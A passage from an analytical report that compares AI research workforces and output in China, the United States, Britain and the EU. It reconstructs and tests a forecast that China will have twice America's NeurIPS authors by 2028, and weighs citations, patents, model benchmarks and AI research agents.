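The study does not cover China's domestic workforce, so it cannot show whether Europe is catching up with China. Within Europe, it found that Germany had more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers and was closing in on Britain. The two countries are also close in the first-author count, where Britain leads by 20.

### Citations and patents

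Digital Science's report called Britain "small but globally impactful", because British papers attract a lot of attention for their number. The Elsevier figures support this. Among British AI papers, 26.7% are in the most-cited tenth of papers worldwide, compared with 18.2% of all AI papers. Patents cite 9% of British AI papers and 7.5% of all AI papers.

About a quarter of British AI papers are highly cited. Times Higher Education wrote instead that Britain produces more than a quarter of all highly cited AI papers, and Sarah Main, a vice-president at Elsevier, described the result in the same way. Britain's share of highly cited papers is about 7% or 8%, because it publishes around 5% of the world's AI papers and they are about one and a half times as likely as the average to be highly cited. That share is still well above its 4% of first authors at NeurIPS.

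Digital Science was less positive about the EU. It found strong collaboration between EU members, but weaker links with the rest of the world and difficulty turning research into patents and other applications. Hung cites a European Commission report that found Europe's research hubs less closely connected than America's, especially in AI. Both findings can be true because Digital Science compared the EU's internal links with its external ones, while the Commission compared Europe's internal links with America's. Patents are an imperfect measure of practical use because companies often keep AI methods secret or release them as open-source software.

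### What Britain has done to attract researchers

In July 2025, Britain announced more than £115 million to recruit researchers from abroad. The largest part is the £54 million Global Talent Fund, described in the UK government's *Leading lights of UK research spearhead search for world's best talent*. Twelve universities and research institutes share the fund equally over five years. The government hoped to attract 60 to 80 people with it, including members of the lead researchers' teams, or roughly £700,000 to £900,000 per person for research, relocation and visas.

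By June 2026, the fund had attracted 18 named researchers, according to the UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK*. Of the ten most recent recruits, only three have descriptions that mention AI. Bryony DuPont uses it to improve energy systems, Markus Tatzgern combines it with extended reality and the study of how people use computers, and Dimitris Angelakis works on quantum computing and "quantum-enhanced AI". The fund was not meant only for AI, so this is not a failure, but it has done little so far to increase Britain's share of AI researchers.

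The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, has a separate £30 million fast-track recruitment scheme. The Royal Society (2025) announced the scheme's first three recruits, who came from American institutions to study black holes, Antarctic ice and embryo development.

The Turing AI Global Fellowships are the scheme most directly aimed at AI. C2D3's *Restricted call*, a notice to researchers at Cambridge, describes up to five fellowships of £4.5 million each over five years, for established AI researchers working outside Britain. In November 2026, UKRI, the government's research funding agency, announced 20 new Turing AI fellows at a cost of more than £39 million. Only three were on the Global scheme, and the other 17 are experts in other subjects, such as particle physics and economic history, who will get help to use AI. Each Global fellow is supposed to build a research group,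 so the scheme should eventually add more than three people, but still few compared with the thousands of Chinese researchers at NeurIPS.

Changes to visas could affect more people. In 2025 the government had no plans to alter existing visa routes, but in the summer of 2026 it expanded the Global Talent visa. More than 100 research businesses, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover, can now host researchers on that visa (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*). The change is too recent for any results.

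### What the EU has done

The EU launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025 with an initial budget of €500 million for 2025 to 2027 (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026 it had raised this to nearly €900 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Over 100 national and regional initiatives aim to attract global research talent* (2026). Member countries and regions had 101 schemes of their own, up from 65 nine months earlier. The European Office of Cyprus's *Choose Europe for Science* puts their combined value at about €1 billion.

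Part of the EU's money goes through the European Research Council (ERC), which funds research in all subjects. Senior researchers who move from outside the EU can request up to €2 million on top of the ERC's Advanced Grants, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Choose Europe for Science*. The ERC has also created seven-year "super grants". An interviewee in Times Higher Education's *ERC banks on new ‘super grants’ to attract top researchers* thought the grants' stability would attract people even more than the money.

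The ERC reports that 164 researchers based outside Europe applied in its 2025 Advanced Grant competition, up from 44 the year before, and 13 won, up from four. Their success rate fell from 9% to about 8%, so the number of winners rose only because more people applied. Nine of the 13 winners worked in the United States and none in China. Seven requested the extra money for setting up a laboratory in Europe.

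British institutions can host these grants because Britain takes part in the EU's research programme. They host 62 of the 2025 winners, more than institutions in any other country and compared with 46 in Germany, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2025 Advanced Grant competition*. Most of these researchers were already in Europe, and the grants cover every subject.

France's own programme chose 46 researchers from 119 applicants in its first round, and 41 of them came from the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *Surge in interest in European jobs despite ‘structural barriers’*. None of these European results is broken down by field, so the number of AI researchers among the recruits is unknown. Most of the awards also came too late to affect NeurIPS 2025.

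The recruits may not be able to stay permanently. Seeber, a researcher interviewed for the same article, warned that European universities tend to favour local candidates for permanent jobs. A newcomer with a generous five-year grant could therefore have to leave when it ends.

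## The projection that China will lead two to one by 2028

The Economist wrote that if the past decade's trend continues, there could be twice as many top researchers (meaning NeurIPS authors) based in China as in America by 2028. That would be a large change within three years, whereas STEM student numbers and European grant funding affect the supply of researchers slowly.

The projection extrapolates from past changes and doesn't model their causes, such as how many people take doctorates or where they find jobs. The Economist did not publish its method, the data it used or a range of possible results.

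The phrase "past decade" is also hard to match to the data in the article. Data on the share of authors working in each country starts in 2019. A chart ranking countries by number of first authors goes back to 2016 but gives the counts only for 2025. Digital Science's chart of career stages begins in 2000 but covers active AI researchers in general, not NeurIPS authors.

The wording also switches from employers to locations. The shares of 37% and 32% are for people in Chinese and American organisations, while the forecast is about people based in each country. These can differ for staff of multinational companies. Researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, for example, work for an American company but are based in China.

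### Reconstructing the forecast

Between 2022 and 2025, China's share of authors rose from 28% to 37%, and America's fell from 42% to 32%. If each share changes by as many percentage points over the next three years, China will have 46% and America 22% in 2028. That ratio, 2.1 to 1, is close to the published figure.

The other obvious method is to extend the ratio itself. The ratio of authors working in China to authors working in America rose from 0.67 in 2022 to 1.16 in 2025, an increase of 73%. Another 73% increase would bring it to 2.0 in 2028.

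The Economist may therefore have used only the last three years, but a longer trend could give the same answer. If the two countries' shares in 2016 were the same as in 2019 (11% for China and 59% for America), straight lines from 2016 to 2025 would lead to about 46% and 23% in 2028, or 2.0 to 1. If China was further behind in 2016 than in 2019, which seems likely, the lines would be steeper and the forecast ratio higher.

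Sheehan and Zhuang had looked at the same trends up to 2022 and warned that they did not bode well for American competitiveness "if left unchanged". They did not give a number or a date.

### How the result depends on the data

The table gives the number of authors in China for each author in America in 2028, calculated by both methods from different starting figures. The last row shows the result if the trend slows after 2025 by the same proportion as it slowed after 2022.

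| Data | Same change in percentage points | Same growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo and The Economist, 2022 to 2025 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2022 to 2025 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| MacroPolo and The Economist, 2019 to 2025 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| MacroPolo and The Economist, with a slowing trend | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The Carnegie Endowment's figures give a higher ratio for 2028 because they put China further behind in 2022, at 27.1% to America's 46.4%, but give almost the same ratio for 2025. On these figures, China would reach two to one slightly before the 2028 conference.

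Starting in 2019 gives an even higher result because it includes the years of fastest growth. The ratio grew 3.6-fold between 2019 and 2022, but only 1.7-fold in the next three years. If its growth keeps slowing at that pace, the ratio will level off below 1.8. With the Carnegie figures for 2022 and 2025, the slowdown is milder, and the ratio would be about 1.8 in 2028 and pass two to one soon afterwards. Three conferences are too few to tell which of these projections is right.

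Sampling error matters more for the forecast than for the 2025 results, because extending a three-year change by another three years doubles any error in the 2025 shares. If the true shares that year were 35% for China and 34% for America, which is within the likely margin of error, the straight-line forecast would be 1.6 to 1. If they were 39% and 30%, it would be 2.8 to 1. Two to one is therefore a reasonable central estimate if the recent trend continues, but a range from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1 would describe the evidence better.

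### What would have to continue

For the forecast to come true, the number of authors in China would have to keep growing much faster than the number in America. The growth rate each country would need depends on the size of the conference. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists 568 accepted papers in 2016, 1,427 in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,275 in 2025, so the total has roughly doubled every three years since 2019.

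If the conference doubles in size again by 2028 and papers have as many authors as now, an American share of 22% would still mean about 38% more authors in America than in 2025. China would need about two and a half times as many as it had in 2025 to reach its projected share. If the conference stays the same size, America would have to lose nearly a third of its authors for the projection to hold, while China would need only about a quarter more.

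The first case fits the evidence on migration better, because most established Chinese researchers in America have stayed there. America's share can fall quickly without the country losing researchers, but only while the conference keeps growing and most of the new places go to authors elsewhere. Another doubling would require about 43,000 submissions at the 2025 acceptance rate, and NeurIPS would have to find reviewers for all of them.

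China could reach the projected 46% by 2028, but only if its recent growth barely slows. About two percentage points of its current share come from authors who took their first degrees elsewhere. If that stays the same, authors of Chinese origin would have to supply the other 44 points. They made up 51% of all authors in 2025, so if that share doesn't grow, 86% of them would have to work in China. China retained 68% in 2025, and even the United States retains only 89%. But if the Chinese-origin share and the retention rate both rise as much as they did between 2022 and 2025, China will reach about 45% in 2028, close to the projection.

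For the projection to hold, the number of people moving to America would also have to fall, or at least be too small to keep up with the conference's growth. About two-thirds of the authors working in America took their first degrees abroad, so America's share depends heavily on new arrivals. If arrivals recovered, the trend would slow, although students who came in 2026 would have little time to publish by 2028.

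The projection also depends on publishing habits staying much the same. If American companies became more secretive and the number of American authors fell by a tenth, a ratio of 2.0 would become 2.2. If Chinese companies began withholding their best methods, the ratio would fall. Either change could make the forecast right or wrong even if no researcher changed jobs.

### Why the shares cannot follow a straight line

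Even if the forecast for 2028 is right, extending the same straight line soon produces impossible results. America's share would fall from 22% in 2028 to 12% in 2031 and 2% in 2034, and would be below zero in 2035. The ratio of China's share to America's would rise from 2.1 to 4.6 and then to 32, because China's share would keep growing while America's approached zero.

Extending the ratio avoids negative shares, but it still puts China ahead by six to one in 2034. This method also assumes that the causes of the change never weaken, and some of them must. If the retention rate kept rising by ten points every three years, it would pass 100% in 2035. Long before that, the people still leaving China would be those with the strongest reasons to go, so each further gain would be harder.

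Growth in the number of Chinese authors also has limits. A university department that did not submit to NeurIPS in 2019 can start submitting only once. After that, its output grows only if it adds researchers or each of them publishes more. The same applies to companies that recently opened AI laboratories.

Such limits may not matter by 2028. Praas and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 conferences and found that China was already the largest contributor and that its contribution was still growing faster than any other region's. So the trend had not stopped by 2025, though it may have slowed.

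### A first test in 2026

A count by country of the papers accepted for the 2026 conference would be an early check on the forecast, but none seems to have appeared yet. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, according to NeurIPS (2026).

If China is on course for two to one in 2028, the ratio of authors in China to authors in America should rise from 1.16 in 2025 to about 1.4 in 2026. For first authors alone, it should rise from 1.19 to slightly over 1.4.

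Comparisons will be misleading if they mix different kinds of count. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 author entries for China and 9,058 for the United States, a ratio of 1.33. It apparently counts people once for each paper they sign, and it uses its own rules to classify affiliations. A ratio of 1.4 in Paper Copilot's 2026 data would therefore be only a small increase. China would need a ratio of about 1.6 on this measure to match the pace of the forecast.

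Two other leading AI conferences have already taken place in 2026. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers and American ones for about 30%, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China while top papers come from the US* (2026). That ratio is also about 1.33, which shows no jump in China's lead. However, researchers submitted these papers only a few months after those for NeurIPS 2025, and the two conferences attract somewhat different work.

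The shares were reversed for oral papers, the 4% that the organisers chose for talks, with about 40% for America and 30% for China. If "top researchers" meant only researchers with oral papers, the ratio of China's share to America's would have to increase more than two-and-a-half-fold to reach two to one. 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes Chinese papers as also dominating the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, with Tsinghua and Peking University in the lead.

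A dispute over American sanctions makes NeurIPS 2026 harder to interpret. In the same week in March that The Economist published its forecast, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the conference would bar submissions from organisations under certain American sanctions. The rule appeared to exclude Chinese companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US sanctioned entities*.

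Chinese scientific bodies objected. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which has close ties to the government, stopped paying for scholars to attend and said it would no longer count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when assessing research funding applications. At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to be area chairs, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

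The organisers soon narrowed the rule. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the NeurIPS website had linked to a government page covering more restrictions than the conference was legally required to follow. The organisers replaced the link and said that the conference welcomed all compliant institutions, as in previous years. It was unclear whether CAST would then reverse its decision.

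The Economist cautions that Chinese researchers may submit to NeurIPS because they need the papers for promotion. If CAST's decision means those papers no longer help with funding, some researchers may send their work elsewhere. China's share would then fall even though the same people were doing the same research in the same places.

A fairly small boycott could hide the trend. If China would otherwise have reached a ratio of 1.4, losing a tenth of its authors would reduce that to about 1.25, and losing a sixth would leave it at the 2025 level. A low figure in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the trend had ended. A ratio of 1.4 or more would be stronger evidence that it was continuing, because China would have reached it despite the dispute.

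Some evidence suggests that the boycott had a limited effect. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of another conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, but Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to it in 2026, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. But a lower rating is a weaker signal than a call for a boycott, so NeurIPS could have lost more papers.

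At least one prominent Chinese scientist, Liu Tie-Yan, is taking part in Sydney as one of the 13 invited speakers. Liu heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy and previously spent more than 20 years at Microsoft's research arm. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first person to give an invited talk at the main venue while working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute.

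The move to Sydney should have much less effect on the comparison than the dispute, because the count includes authors who don't attend. It might encourage more Australians to submit, but Australia had only 455 author entries in Paper Copilot's 2025 data, so doubling that would barely change the shares of China and America. Analysts will also have to decide whether to include the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS added to the 2026 programme, but these are too few to change the ratio by much, even if most come from one country.

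## Whether more researchers have meant better AI

A two-to-one lead in conference authors would matter mainly because of what those authors produce. China already leads America on most counts of papers, citations and patents, but American companies still make the strongest models. The gap between the two countries' models has narrowed since 2023, while the number of NeurIPS authors working in China was overtaking the number working in America. That timing is consistent with more researchers leading to better AI, but chips, money and access to American models also affected the gap.

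### Papers, citations and patents

Ellis reports that Hook found China published as many AI papers in 2024 as America, Britain and the EU combined, and received more than 40% of the world's citation attention. On some measures of patenting and company research, China's figures were ten times America's.

The number of papers adds little information beyond the number of researchers. By Hook's totals, researchers in China and the West published about the same number of papers each, as one would expect when only people who publish are counted.

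Citations are a better guide to quality, but the sources give different figures. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that China received 20.6% of citations and America 12.6% in the AI Index's figures for 2024. That is about half the share Hook gives for China, probably because the AI Index defines AI research more broadly. The Next Web (2026) puts China's share of publications in the same index at 23.2%. If both shares cover the same papers, the average Chinese AI paper receives about 11% fewer citations than the world average.

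China does better among the most influential papers. It accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. A large and uneven system can have both a slightly weak average and a strong top group. Brookings similarly argues that even a small percentage of excellent graduates is a large number of people in a country of China's size.

Chinese papers also get an unusually large share of their citations from other Chinese papers. *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao of 44 million publications in all fields. They found that 58% to 68% of citations to Chinese publications came from within China, although China produced 32% of the world's publications in 2022.

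A rough calculation shows how much domestic citations could matter in AI. Suppose that Chinese papers make 40 of every 100 AI citations and also receive 40, 25 of them from other Chinese papers. The other 15 come from the 60 citations that foreign papers make, so China's share of foreign citations would be 25%, compared with 40% of all citations. The headline share exaggerates how much the rest of the world relies on Chinese research. Domestic citations still have value, though, since many of the people best placed to use a new AI method work in China. Removing domestic citations would also lower America's total.

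Like the conference samples, these measures leave out the work that American companies keep secret. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI.

China's biggest lead is in patents, which are the weakest evidence of the three. The Next Web gives China 69.7% of AI patents and describes them as filings, while Stanford HAI refers to patents granted. Anyone can file an application, but a patent office has to approve it before a patent is granted. Chinese local governments also subsidised patenting for years, which rewarded applications for inventions of little value.

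If China has three times as many AI researchers as America and ten times as many patents, it has more than three times as many patents per researcher. A lower threshold for patenting is a more plausible reason than Chinese researchers being that much more inventive, and Stanford HAI found that American patents have a higher impact.

AI has also become a tool in other sciences, where the two countries lead on different measures. In *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (2026), Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson of FutureTech, an MIT research group, examined scientific papers from 2012 to 2024 that used foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They used language models to detect which papers had used a foundation model, since a paper can mention one without using it.

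China and America had similar totals over the last five years of the data, but China was well ahead in 2024. China also led in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning takes more expertise than using a model unchanged. By 2024, American papers used models that were on average 2.2 times as large as those in Chinese papers. American papers also had more scientific impact, even when the models were similar in size.

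Impact here means citations and the journal's standing, so it depends partly on reputation. Chinese papers tend to cite one another, which should have raised China's score, but America still scored higher. The results support the view that a large workforce helps a technology spread, but they don't show that it produces the most important science. The data also end before DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025 and the many capable Chinese models that followed.

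### How close Chinese models are to American ones

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". The evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess Elo ratings. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

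The AI Index expresses this 39-point gap as 2.7%, but a percentage has little meaning on an Elo scale because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction about votes. The usual Elo formula is more useful because it converts a lead of *d* points into a predicted probability that voters will prefer the leading model, 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

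| Date | American lead in Arena points | Expected share of votes for the American model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | more than 300 | more than 85% |
| February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 39 | 56% |

American models went from winning nearly every comparison to winning slightly more than half. But their lead was larger in March 2026 than it had been a year earlier.

Arena measures which answers people prefer, and two models of different ability may both answer easy questions well. Stanford HAI also cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies can test several private versions of a model on the site and train on data from it. A high score may therefore partly reflect tuning to the preferences of Arena's voters.

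The gap is larger on harder tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capabilities. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap remained even when DeepSeek R1 nearly tied for first place on Arena.

A gap in months also depends on how analysts calculate it, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model and three if measured from the July model. A straight line between the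 two American scores reaches 105 in April, which gives a gap of six months. To avoid choosing either extreme, scaling01 prefers fitting smooth lines of this kind.

Chinese companies gained ground during 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had also taken first place worldwide for coding by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is state-owned, and its figure may not use the same scale as Bloomberg's. Neither figure is comparable with the AI Index's 2.7%, which was published in March and was already below Bloomberg's "record low" for June.

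Estimates of the gap in months changed less. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report in September also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier and found them far cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones and Mozilla compared countries, but the comparisons largely overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

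In late 2026 the strongest public models still come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The gap could widen again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The reasons include American export controls on chips, immature Chinese alternatives and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

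### Head count against chips, capital and exceptional teams

China's position relative to America varies enormously with the measure:

| Measure | China | United States | China relative to America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI researchers, newer Digital Science totals | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 times |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 times |
| First authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 2,152 | 1,810 | 1.2 times |
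| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 | 0.6 times |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 0.04 times |

The model counts come from the AI Index's website. In April, Rogelberg reported 50 models for America and 30 for China, presumably from an earlier version, but the ratio is nearly the same.

Hook expects China's large trained workforce to start a great many companies and spread AI through the economy. Some evidence supports the second prediction. In 2024, 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers, which Ellis contrasts with the concentration of Western research in a few hubs. Chinese scientists have also adopted foundation models rapidly.

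*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading frontier laboratories in America and a changing group of dozens in China, each strong enough to affect the price of AI. A large pool of researchers may make the most difference to the number of good laboratories. Both countries already have enough specialists to train a frontier model, so more researchers can staff additional laboratories without making the best one any better.

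The evidence on new companies is still against Hook. America funded 1,953 new AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, so China had fewer than 200. Private investment figures leave out Chinese government money and firms that grow without outside investors, but those omissions would have to be very large to close the gap. According to Ellis, Hook also found that America has a stronger start-up scene, though China is catching up fast. Nearly half of China's researchers are students, so many of the companies Hook expects would not exist yet.

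Huang claims that winning developers decides the race, but developers are a different group from researchers. Developers choose which chips and models to build on, and the tools they write make those products more useful to other developers. A slightly weaker model that is free to download can therefore become widely used. Low prices and open weights help Chinese companies attract developers, and some American start-ups already build on Kimi.

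However, American projects still attract the most attention on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Stanford HAI reports that they have 30 million stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Stars accumulate over many years, so the totals are slow to reflect changes in what developers use. Neither star totals nor the number of conference authors can show which country's projects are gaining developers now.

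The opposing view is that chips, capital and a few exceptional teams matter more than the number of researchers. America's lead in investment is far larger than China's lead in researchers, and America has the best models. Europe shows that having many publishing researchers is not enough by itself to produce the best models. The EU has more active AI researchers than America in Digital Science's count, but its best-placed company in the AI Index's Arena chart, the French firm Mistral, was 87 points behind Anthropic.

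DeepSeek gives some support to both sides. The small core team behind R1 supports the argument for exceptional teams, but the company recruited mainly from Chinese universities, and a country that educates more researchers has a better chance of producing such a team. Brookings goes further, arguing that the conditions that produce talent, rather than chips or subsidies, are the core of the competition. Its argument relies heavily on DeepSeek and Manus, and two successful companies cannot show how often a large pool of graduates leads to such a success.

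DeepSeek's methods suggest that skill can partly make up for a shortage of chips. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET thought that export controls had probably pushed the company to use memory more efficiently and to train on synthetic (computer-generated) data. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories more generally as narrowing the gap through efficiency.

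American federal agencies gave another explanation for the progress, accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only reason. If distillation explains much of the progress, though, the narrow gap between Chinese and American models partly reflects the work of researchers in America and overstates what China's own workforce achieved. A Chinese company can use distillation to follow closely behind American models, but it cannot easily overtake them that way.

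It may become easier to tell these explanations apart over the next few years. From 2023 to 2025, China gained researchers and its models improved, so talent could have been the cause. If the gap with American models now grows to nine months while China's lead in researchers also grows, chips and access to American models will look more important. The case for talent will be stronger if Chinese models keep pace despite tighter restrictions.

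### When AI does part of the research

Anyone who uses head counts to measure research assumes that each person accounts for a roughly stable amount of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's internal use of AI agents, gives reasons to doubt this. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

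OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents would be worth 100 without them, so each would count for about 1.7. Chinese researchers have agents too, so the effect on China's lead depends on how much better the American agents are and how many each laboratory can afford to run. If every American researcher had frontier agents and no Chinese researcher had any, China's lead in active researchers would shrink from 3.6 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, and the United States would overtake it in NeurIPS first authors.

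Using AI agents for research makes money and chips more important. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A laboratory with plenty of computing power can therefore add research labour without hiring anyone, and America has far more capital for this than China.

People still do much of the most important work. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, although its Codex agents helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

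If agents mainly take over routine experiments, experienced researchers who can choose problems and check results will become more valuable relative to students. China would then lose more than America, because students make up a larger share of its AI researchers. But agents could also let students do work that used to require years of experience, which would favour the country with more students.

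Publication counts may also become less reliable. If AI agents help a researcher write three papers a year instead of one, that researcher could newly qualify as "active" in a database that requires several papers. The database's count of AI researchers would then rise even if nobody had entered the field.
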